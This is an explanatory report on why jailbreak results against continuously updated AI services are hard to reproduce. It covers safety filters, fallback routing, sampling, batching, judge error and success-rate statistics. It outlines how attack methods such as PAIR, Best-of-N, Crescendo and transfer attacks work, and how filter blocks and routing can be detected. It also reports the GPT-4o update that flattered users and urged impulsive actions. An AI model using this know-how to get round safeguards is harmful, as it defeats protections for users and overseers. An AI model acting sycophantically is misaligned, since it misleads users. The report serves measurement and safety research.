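# Reproducibility of attacks on AI services that are continuously updated

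## What does it mean to reproduce an attack on a live AI service?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce something that its safety training, or the filters around it, should block. Researchers regularly publish jailbreaks against ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These are live services, meaning hosted products or programming interfaces (APIs) whose operators can at any time change the model, the instructions that precede the user's text, the filters, the routing and the serving software. A reader who repeats a published jailbreak months later often gets a refusal where the original researchers got an answer. The operator may have fixed the weakness, or an unrelated update may have changed the model's behaviour. The original result may also have been luck, or the reader's account may get stricter treatment than the researchers' account did. Choosing between these explanations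 requires knowing what the second test held constant.

Researchers who study installed software can usually hold everything constant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of how well a model writes exploits for Firefox 147. Mozilla patched the flaws in Firefox 148, but the test still works because Anthropic runs the old version's JavaScript engine in a container. The model gets five attempts at each of 50 categories of crash. ExploitBench, also described there, supplies vulnerable builds of Chrome's JavaScript engine for 41 known flaws, and programs with fixed rules grade the results. Anyone who keeps those builds can attack the same target in five years, but nobody outside OpenAI can do that with last spring's ChatGPT.

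A tester can keep an unchanged copy of software that runs on their own machine, such as Firefox, and repeat an attack on it. The same is true of an open-weight AI model, because anyone can download its parameters. A live AI service is more like somebody else's website, where a flaw disappears on the day the owner repairs it.

### The path of one request

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a hosted AI service into five layers and observes that customers can see what the provider served only through the interface. A researcher who tests a jailbreak from outside is also a customer. How much of the service can they configure, and how much can they observe?

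The result of an attack can depend on the account that sends it as well as on the prompt. OpenAI's help pages say that a high volume of recent requests flagged as potentially risky, in cybersecurity or biology, can trigger extra safety checks on every request from that account to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, including harmless ones. Activity in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can affect ChatGPT and vice versa. The checks are temporary, but OpenAI gives no fixed duration. Because jailbreak studies usually send many risky-looking requests, later prompts in an experiment may face stricter checks than earlier ones, and a replicator with a new account may face looser checks. The account also has an access tier, which a caller can apply for but cannot choose. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes one, Daybreak Red, that gives separately approved customers models trained for security work.

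Next, the caller names a model. Some names refer to a snapshot, a version that the provider says it will not change, and calling a snapshot by name is known as pinning the model. A snapshot's name need not contain a date. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, Claude model names have not included dates since the 4.6 generation, but each still identifies a pinned version. Other names are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer snapshot. Google, for example, moves its "latest" aliases with every new release and gives two weeks' notice by email. Even if a snapshot never changes, the operator can still change the rest of the service.

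The result of an attack can depend on the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's text. The operator writes this prompt in a chat product, but people who use an API usually write their own. When Anthropic tested its new model on claude.ai, the safety instructions in that site's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. A jailbreak that works through the API may therefore fail in the chat product on the same day.

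A service may also have filters, which are separate classifiers that screen the model's inputs or outputs. Fable 5.1 has two for cybersecurity. A probe reads the model's internal activations on all traffic and escalates anything that looks cyber-related, and a second language model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. Callers can't configure these filters, but they can see some of the outcome. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns a normal response with "refusal" as its stop reason and, in most cases, a category such as "cyber" or "bio". This lets a researcher distinguish a filter's block from a refusal that the model wrote itself. The consequences of a flag depend on the product. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that a flagged action by GPT-6 Astra may go to the user for review in ChatGPT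 or Codex, whereas the task stops if it is running through the API.

A router may now pass the request to a different model. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 hands flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. On the API, this fallback is off unless the caller turns it on, and the response names the model that answered. Once a conversation has fallen back, later requests in it that allow fallback can go straight to the older model for about an hour, and Anthropic notes that these replies carry no marker of a handoff. A researcher who repeats a test by sending the same conversation again ten minutes later may therefore never reach Fable 5.1, and only the model field and the usage record would show this. Other operators have been slower to show such switches. When OpenAI began to reroute flagged requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, its *Cyber Safety* page said that a notice already in a test version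 of one client would reach the others "in the next few days".

The model that receives a request generates its reply by drawing tokens (words or parts of words) one after another from a probability distribution, so two identical requests can get different replies. Callers can adjust some settings. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels of reasoning effort. Providers also withdraw settings. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* warns that the API returns an error if a caller tries to switch off the model's thinking or to write the opening of its reply in advance. An attack that needs either setting cannot be sent to these models, so it has not failed against them in any meaningful sense.

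The output filter acts last and can stop a reply partway through. If the caller receives text as the model writes it, everything before the block has already arrived. If the caller waits for the complete response and has fallback enabled, Anthropic omits the partial text and the fallback model starts a new answer. The same event might count as a success in one laboratory and a failure in another because their programs collect replies differently. Anthropic tells developers to discard partial output, which is sensible for a product but questionable when the aim is to measure what leaked.

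Careful logging would capture much of this path, but not all of it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an AI newsletter issue, quotes Anthropic's description of some safeguards in Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, against requests that could help build competing models. These safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and would work by methods such as modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic's documentation now lists a visible refusal category for such requests. Under the arrangement Interconnects describes, however, a researcher could have saved every field of every response and still not known that the service had altered the prompt.

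### One model, two names

Papers commonly identify their target by model name, but two names can refer to the same weights with different safeguards. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 as "two configurations" of one language model. They have identical weights but separate names in the API. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users.

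Suppose a team with Mythos access reports a successful attack in cybersecurity, and a reader with an ordinary account sends the same prompt to Fable 5.1 and is blocked. The reader has tested the same parameters, but the reader's request met a filter that the team's request may never have met. The failure is therefore no evidence that the model changed or that the team made a mistake.

If the reader has fallback on and gets a bland, harmless answer instead of a block, Opus 4.8 probably produced it. Anthropic published no separate cyber results for Fable 5.1 because its classifiers fired so consistently in testing that Fable's performance on those tasks was nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. So a service can offer the same weights under two names, or use two different sets of weights to answer requests sent to one name.

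The name "Mythos 5.1" also covers several different targets. Anthropic relaxes the life-science safeguards for users vetted through one programme and plans to relax the cyber safeguards for users vetted through another. It ran its own cyber tests with safeguards completely off. To identify what a test attacked, a paper would have to give the model's name, the product or API, the access tier, the state of the safeguards and the date.

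### Notation for a changing target

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, offer a compact way to write this down. A system L receives a prompt P under a configuration φ, which covers such things as the system prompt and the sampling settings, and produces a reply L(P; φ). A judge J, who may be a person or another model, reads the reply and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. On a live service the system and its configuration both need a date, t, so the outcome of a single attempt is

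J(L_t(P; φ_t))

A replicator who has the original prompt controls P. The operator controls L_t, which includes the model, filters, router and serving software. The caller chooses some of the settings in the configuration φ_t, and the operator chooses the rest.

The judge that scores the attacks is often a threat to reproducibility too. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) sets the target's temperature, which governs how random its word choice is, to zero "to ensure reproducibility", but it uses GPT-4, also a hosted model, to decide which attacks succeeded. A later team that scores its replies in the same way relies on a second live service to measure the first.

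Months later, then, every term except P may have changed. With Firefox 147 the tester can keep all of them.

Changes in L_t and φ_t have different causes. A fix is a change the operator makes to stop a reported attack. It may block a single prompt or remove the weakness behind it. Drift is a change in behaviour over time that nobody made to stop the attack in question. A silent update is any change the operator does not announce, so it may well contain a fix. Announced updates can also cause drift, and the model may keep its name afterwards. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API without renaming it. All of these changes can look the same to a replicator, who sees that an attack that used to succeed now fails.

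### Replay and re-run

So far P has been a fixed piece of text, but researchers often publish an attack method, a procedure that produces attack prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish a method from an attack instance, which turns one harmful request into one attack prompt. A method takes a system to practise on, a set of harmful requests and a judge, and returns a set of attack instances.

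Researchers can repeat a published attack in two ways. A replay resends the saved prompts unchanged, while a re-run applies the method from scratch to the current service. If the replay fails and the re-run succeeds, the old wording has stopped working but the method can still find wording that works. In that case, a researcher who only tried the replay would wrongly report that the attack no longer works.

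How far apart the two tests lie depends on the method. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* uses three that make the point nicely:

- PAIR has an attacker model write a prompt and refine it over repeated rounds. When it practises on the target itself, its saved prompts suit the service as it stood during those rounds, and a replay against a later version puts them at a disadvantage. A re-run adapts to the new version, though if the attacker model is also a hosted one, that may have changed as well.
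- LAA uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. A re-run needs a service that still returns them. A replay needs only the text.
- AutoDAN requires access to the model's internals, which no outsider has on a live service. Researchers can still develop prompts on an open-weight model and send them to the hosted target, a procedure known as a transfer attack.

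Transfer attacks are the easiest to replicate. Researchers can keep a copy of the practice model used to develop the prompts, so a re-run can start from the same model as the original study. If the re-run produces similar prompts but they now fail, the cause is the target, the judge or chance rather than the method.

### Three kinds of claim

Whether a repeat confirms a published attack also depends on what the publication claimed.

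The weakest claim is that the attack worked at least once, on a particular service on a particular date. A single genuine success makes this permanently true. A trustworthy record of the prompt and reply would confirm it if an independent judge agrees that the reply was harmful, and so would a second success before the service changes. A replay that succeeds a year later makes the original report more believable, but strictly it shows only that the attack worked on a new version. A replay that fails a year later gives the value of J for a different L, so it does not refute the report.

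Reproducing a claim that the attack works at a stated rate requires more evidence. The rate usually reported is the attack success rate (ASR), which means little without a counting rule. Suppose a team makes ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, and exactly one attempt succeeds for every request. The ASR is 10% if the team counts attempts, but 100% if it counts requests that succeeded at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals are in scope and what the attacker may do. To confirm a published rate, a second team would need to make a fresh and sufficiently large set of attempts on the same service, with comparable requests, the same counting rule and a judge that applies the same criteria. The two rates would have to agree within sampling error. If the service has changed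 in the meantime, even an accurate new rate may provide little evidence about the old one.

The claim that one method beats another is the hardest to support. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a new method with an ASR of 0.65 and an older one with 0.40. Saying that 0.65 exceeds 0.40 only describes the attempts that the researchers made. Saying that the new method would also do better on other attempts is an inference, which requires statistics. Calling it the superior method is an evaluation, which also requires that success rates capture what "superior" ought to mean. An attacker with little money, for example, might prefer the cheaper method. In their medical analogy, a trial compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new, and no sample is large enough to make that comparison valid.

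To confirm a claim that one attack method outperforms another, a second team would run both methods on one service over the same period, with the same requests, judge and number of permitted attempts, and check whether the same method does better. If the methods adapt to their target, replaying the original prompts is not enough. Each set of prompts was fitted to a version of the service that may no longer exist, so a replay would favor the method whose prompts happened to keep working better as the service changed.

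## How much of a failed repeat is chance?

A jailbreak can work once and fail later even if the service hasn't changed. The model samples its words at random, the server's arithmetic varies slightly with the number of users, and a judge model may label the same reply differently when grading it twice. A replicator who gets a refusal needs to know how often the prompt would have failed on the day it first worked.

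### How a model chooses its words

At each step a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If token i has logit z_i, the model picks it with probability

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens and T is the temperature. A low temperature magnifies the differences between scores, and a high one flattens them. Suppose only two tokens could plausibly open a reply, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer, and the refusal token's logit is higher by 2. At T = 1 the model starts to answer about 12% of the time. At T = 0.5 this falls to 2%, and at T = 2 it rises to 27%. The formula has no value at T = 0, so there the software simply takes the highest-scoring token, which is known as greedy decoding. In this example it would always refuse.

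Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one, so one unlikely draw near the start can determine the rest of the reply.

To measure how often refusals vary between repeats, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that fix the sequence of random draws) at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 replies. When only the seed varied, the label changed for an average of 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0.

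Some of these changes are small. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the overall share of unstable requests, those for which fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label, fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Instability also varied by topic. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text were unstable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Larsen used plain harmful requests and small models, so his percentages don't carry over to jailbreaks against Claude or ChatGPT. A jailbreak that barely works could well be less stable than a plain request that the model nearly always refuses, but he did not test that.

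Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature for 100 harmful requests and found that the average success rate on a single try hardly changed until the highest settings, but the success probabilities of individual prompts spread out a great deal. Two teams could therefore report the same average and still disagree about which prompts work.

### Why temperature 0 still varies on a shared server

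Researchers often choose greedy decoding because it involves no random draws, as *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* did. But it doesn't guarantee identical replies on a hosted service. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each at temperature 0 to two Claude models through a commercial API. The replies were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

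*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, gives the best available explanation, which starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model computes its logits from an enormous number of such sums.

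Thinking Machines disputes engineers' common explanation that replies vary because the hardware adds up results in whatever order the processor cores finish. The same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on one graphics chip, gives identical results down to the last bit, and the computation behind each token normally contains no step that depends on that order. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server would return exactly the same replies.

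No user can reproduce the full set of requests a server is handling, because it includes everyone else's. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the service is. Batch size determines how the kernels, small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, divide the work. In a large batch, each core can handle one request's whole sum. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits one sum across several cores and then adds the partial results. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The difference is usually too small to matter, but if two tokens have nearly equal scores, it can change which one ranks first, and the two replies then diverge from that token onward.

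Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct replies, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

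The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When an ordinary kernel processes 1,000 tokens of earlier text, it might split them into four pieces of 250, or into a different number of pieces under a different load. The batch-invariant kernel always splits them into three pieces of 256 and a final piece of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

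The batch-invariant software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software took. An operator could choose to accept that slowdown, but a caller cannot force the operator to do so. Setting a seed does not help either, because a seed only fixes random draws and greedy decoding makes none.

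A model can change the wording of its response without changing its decision about whether to refuse. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) changed the batch conditions for three small models at temperature 0 and found that 0.51% of the safety labels changed. He then read 63 of the candidate cases by hand and found only 17 real changes of behaviour. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the automatic scoring had mislabelled. This lowered his estimate to about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the uncorrected rate ranged from zero to 2.39%.

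To check whether batching was the cause, Kadadekar also reran 55 cases that had already looked unstable. Standard kernels produced 22 label changes, and batch-invariant kernels produced none. This is good evidence that batching caused those 22 changes, but much weaker evidence about large hosted models, because the kernel test used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on one type of server.

His 0.16% is much lower than Larsen's 7.8% at the same temperature, but Larsen's figure counts any disagreement among five replies, uses three labels instead of a plain split between refusal and compliance, and includes errors by the judge. Neither figure measures how often batching flips a jailbreak on ChatGPT, but together they suggest that at temperature 0 batching is usually a minor cause of failed repeats.

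Researchers who run models on their own machines can also get different replies when they batch prompts. In *AdversariaLLM*, which describes a toolbox for jailbreak research, Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues (2025) compare greedy replies to batched prompts with replies to the same prompts sent one at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two matched only 19% of the time with the standard software and 71% of the time with their own. They consider the original discrepancy too large for rounding to explain, which points to faults in how the standard software handles batches of prompts with different lengths.

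### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose a saved prompt succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The probability of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, because the only alternative is k failures in a row. The probability that all k tries succeed is p^k. With ten tries, the two rules give very different results:

| Success probability per try | At least one success in 10 | All 10 succeed |
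|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.1% | under 0.001% |
| 30% | 97.2% | under 0.001% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 34.9% |

A prompt that works half the time is thus almost certain to count as a success under the first rule and a failure under the second. If a paper reports that such a prompt succeeded within ten tries, a reader who sends it once has a 50% chance of failing even if nothing has changed.

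A prompt that works a quarter of the time can plausibly fail ten times in a row. If a replicator sends a prompt ten times and gets ten refusals, the largest success rate that would produce this result at least 5% of the time solves (1 − p)^10 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 26%. Pushing this one-sided 95% bound below 10% takes 29 consecutive failures, below 5% takes 59, and below 1% takes 299. Even a 1% success rate might be enough for an attacker who can automate requests.

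Showing that a rate has fallen takes more data, since both measurements contain chance. A standard formula for the number of tries needed in each of two groups is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates and p̄ is their average. The constants correspond to a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. To tell 50% from 30%, each group needs about 93 tries. To tell 50% from 45%, each needs about 1,565.

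In a small replication, even a large drop in success rate can be due to chance. Suppose a prompt worked in eight out of ten tries last year and works in three out of ten now. If the true rate had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time by Fisher's exact test, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% threshold.

It is also optimistic to assume that repeated tries on a live service are independent. If OpenAI tightens its account checks partway through, the fiftieth try is made against a different service from the first. More tries would then reduce the random error but introduce a new bias.

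### One average for many requests

The formulas above apply to a single prompt with a single success probability. Published attack success rates are usually averages over many harmful requests, and putting such an average into them can give badly wrong results.

Prompt injection is a related kind of attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan recorded a 4.7% success rate on one attempt against Claude Opus 4.5. If every case had a 4.7% chance per attempt, the rate would reach 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100, but the benchmark recorded 33.6% and 63%. Anthropic's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), show a similar gap. The success rate was 3.1% on one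 attempt and 20.0% within 15, where the same calculation would give 38%. This is probably because attacks succeed quickly in some cases and almost never in others, so most of the later attempts are made on the hard cases.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, build this variation into the model. They assume that each harmful request has its own success probability, and that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For large N, the share of requests with at least one success in N tries is then approximately

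ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The number α determines how quickly extra tries pay off. If α is 0.4, for instance, doubling the number of tries removes only about a quarter of the remaining failures.

They compared this with a common shortcut, which estimates each request's chance of success from a few tries and then applies the simple formula to each request. In one test, they used an attack called Jailbreak-R1 on GPT-4.1-mini, a hosted model, with ten tries per request. The shortcut predicted that 70.57% of requests would succeed within 50 tries, and the Beta model predicted 93.05%. The actual figure was 93.3%. The shortcut's prediction was too low because it assumes that a request that failed all ten tries can never succeed.

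Even the ranking of two methods may depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly altered the letters of a request did worse than a trained prompt generator with one try but better with 15 tries.

Repeated tries at one request are also less informative than the same number of tries at different requests. Feng and colleagues simulate 159 requests with α = 0.4 and β = 4. With those values, ten tries per request make 1,590 attempts, but they estimate the average over harmful requests in general only about as precisely as 600 independent attempts would. A replicator who reuses the original requests avoids much of this problem, because the same easy and hard cases appear in both studies.

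### Prompts that were lucky the first time

Researchers usually save the prompts that worked. This selection makes a later replay look worse even if nothing has changed.

Suppose an attack method produces 100 prompts, of which ten succeed 80% of the time and 90 succeed 10% of the time. The researchers try each prompt once and keep the ones that succeed. On average, they keep eight strong prompts and nine weak ones. If they replay these 17 prompts on the same afternoon, they should expect about 43% to succeed. A reader who sees "17 successful jailbreaks" in the paper and reproduces seven of them may conclude that the provider has fixed most of the rest.

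Requiring a second success before saving a prompt would, under the same assumptions, leave about six strong prompts and one weak one, and raise the expected replay rate to 71%. The original researchers can run this check with little effort on the day of the attack, but nobody can run it once the service has changed.

### "The Great Pretender"

The most direct study of inconsistent jailbreak results is *The Great Pretender* (May 2026), in which Monteuuis and colleagues also report their test of the two Claude models. They ran four attack methods against five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and used two versions of Llama Guard 3, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, as judges. Of the four methods, PAIR and TAP have a second model refine the prompts, Best-of-N tries many random variations of a request, and Crescendo works up to the harmful request over several turns.

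Their metric counts a jailbreak as successful only if all k evaluations return a harmful verdict. If r_j is 1 for a harmful verdict on evaluation j and 0 otherwise, the score for one prompt is the product

CAS(r, k) = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k

and the attack success rate is the share of prompts with a score of 1. Moving from one evaluation to ten lowered this rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, target and judge that they compared. The largest drop came from Best-of-N against the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with the larger judge. PAIR fell from 96% to 80%. The order of the attacks stayed the same, with PAIR ahead of TAP and TAP ahead of Best-of-N.

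These drops seem to come entirely from the judge giving different verdicts on different occasions. With the judge's temperature at 0, the success rate was exactly the same after ten evaluations as after one. If each evaluation had drawn a fresh reply from a target that sometimes refused, the rate should have fallen even at that setting. The experiment therefore doesn't support reading the drops as the share of jailbreaks that would fail on a replay.

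A small amount of judge noise is enough to produce PAIR's drop from 96% to 80%. If the judge repeats a harmful verdict 98% of the time, nine further evaluations lower the rate to 96% × 0.98⁹, or 80%. Requiring a harmful verdict on all ten evaluations is a stricter standard than requiring it on one, so it gives a lower rate whenever the judge is at all random. Monteuuis and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the single-evaluation rate inflated.

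They also applied the stricter standard when creating attacks, keeping a prompt only if it succeeded ten times in a row. This raised the later ten-evaluation success rate by 12 to 30 points over keeping prompts after one success. The increase fits the point about lucky prompts and is probably the paper's most useful result for anyone who saves prompts to replay later.

One reason for caution is that the researchers ran no jailbreaks against a live service, because they believed this would breach the providers' terms. Another is that their account of the judge's temperature is inconsistent. In the summary of their contributions, they write that raising it from 0 to 1.0 inflates the single-evaluation success rate by up to 54 points. In the results section, the same change lowers success rates by 15 to 54 points, and the largest fall is Crescendo's, from 86% to 32% at ten evaluations. The results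 section is more believable, because one would expect a fall under the all-k rule.

The sample size is unclear as well. The results section mentions an evaluation set of ten prompts, on which a single flip moves the rate by ten points. An appendix calculates confidence intervals from 1,000 prompts with five seeds each. Yet the paper draws its prompts from JailbreakBench, which according to Beyer and colleagues contains only 100 harmful prompts. The difference matters for the Wilson interval, the method that Monteuuis and colleagues use to express uncertainty about a rate:

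[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For an observed rate of 80%, the interval is roughly 79% to 81% with 5,000 runs. With 50 runs (ten prompts and five seeds), it is 67% to 89%, which is wider than several of the paper's smaller differences.

### Judges that are noisy, and judges that are wrong

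Larsen measured judge noise more cleanly, by checking whether the judge gave identical replies the same label. He used requests for which a model had produced the same text, byte for byte, five times at temperature 0, so the target can't have caused any change in label. His judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels for one of 643 such requests with Llama 3.1 8B, but for nine of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B. Larsen notes that he ran the judge at its default temperature, which probably contributed to the mixed labels.

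Switching judges has a larger effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 replies, so a replicator who uses a different judge could get a different label for about one reply in nine even if the target hasn't changed. When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the share of requests with changing labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. The filter may also have removed real borderline behaviour, so this drop doesn't measure judge error alone.

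Running a judge at temperature 0 makes its verdicts more repeatable, but they can still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared automated judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. The study left out hosted models partly because providers update them without notice and partly because harmful queries often led to account suspensions. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, several judges did little better than guessing. One was right only 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests.

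The sample behind this result was unusually hard because people labelled only replies that a first automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals. A judge that performs near chance on these cases might do much better on everything a model writes. The paper also appears to have swapped two percentages, giving 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. If the counts are right, people considered only 22% of the flagged replies harmful.

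A judge's false alarms add up when an attack makes many tries. Suppose a model never complies with a harmful request, but the judge wrongly flags one in 100 of its harmless replies. If each request gets 100 tries and one flag counts as success, the formula for repeated tries gives an attack success rate of 63%. With 300 tries it gives 95%. Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 tries per request. When Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms in one comparison, its success rate fell from the highest among the attacks to the lowest. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request before claiming success. A reader who replays a prompt that was counted as a success because of a false alarm will probably get a harmless reply, as the original researchers did.

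## What changes in a live service, and how can an outsider detect it?

Sampling, batching and noisy judges can make a jailbreak fail even when the service hasn't changed. Services also change, and the cases that several operators explained in 2025 together involved the model, the serving software, the system prompt and the routing of requests.

### Changes that operators have acknowledged

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed a change to the model's default personality that had relied too heavily on short-term user feedback.

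OpenAI did not make this update to stop an attack, so it counts as drift. It may still have affected attacks, because an overly agreeable model might comply with requests that the previous version refused. A researcher who found jailbreaks on 27 April and replayed them on 2 May would have tested two different versions of GPT-4o. The rollback also reached users at different times. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by 29 April, while paying users had to wait until later that day. For some hours, a free user and a paying user could have sent the same prompt to "GPT-4o" and reached different models. This was not the first revision. Willison (2025), who blogs about software and AI, notes that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch.

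A service can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes weeks of poor replies from Claude in August and September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs, which InfoQ (2025) summarises:

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers, apparently by confusing ordinary servers with those for very long inputs. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
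- A misconfiguration on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, corrupted some output. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.
- A latent compiler bug interfered with the step that picks out the likeliest next tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of hardware, and each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the problems went unnoticed inside the company for too long. An outside researcher with a few hundred saved replies would have had little chance of diagnosing them.

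The routing error would have made attack success rates especially hard to measure. Kellogg (2025) points out in *Anthropic full postmortem* that routing was "sticky", so a session that had gone to the wrong servers kept going there. Twenty tries in one session might all have reached faulty servers, or none might have. A tester who treated the 20 tries as independent would have been far too confident in the result.

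Anthropic also said that it never reduces model quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load" (quoted in Willison, 2025), contrary to a popular suspicion about hosted models. Users have no direct way to check this claim.

A provider can change the system prompt without training the model or adding hardware. In three incidents in 2025, users of the social network X received xAI's chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Two of the incidents were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. A researcher who called Grok through the API with their own system prompt would presumably have noticed nothing, because the incidents concerned the product on X.

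Finally, an operator can send certain requests to a different model. In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found no indication that this router also operates for API calls to GPT-4o. Operators began rerouting flagged requests on GPT-5.3-Codex and Fable 5.1 in 2026. A jailbreak study may trigger such a switch constantly, although ordinary requests, such as those for recipes, rarely will.

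### One name, two dates

Outsiders tried to measure such changes well before these admissions. The best-known attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models are long out of date, but the study includes a rare before-and-after test of a jailbreak. Chen and colleagues asked 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, both plainly and inside a popular jailbreak from the internet, and labelled all the replies by hand.

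| Share of questions answered | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

The drop from 78% to 31% is far too large to be chance with 100 questions. Chen and colleagues think OpenAI probably gave GPT-4 a stronger safety layer in June. That is plausible, but a side effect of some other training could have produced the same results. The same jailbreak still worked almost every time on GPT-3.5, so a reader who tried it there in June would have concluded that nothing had changed.

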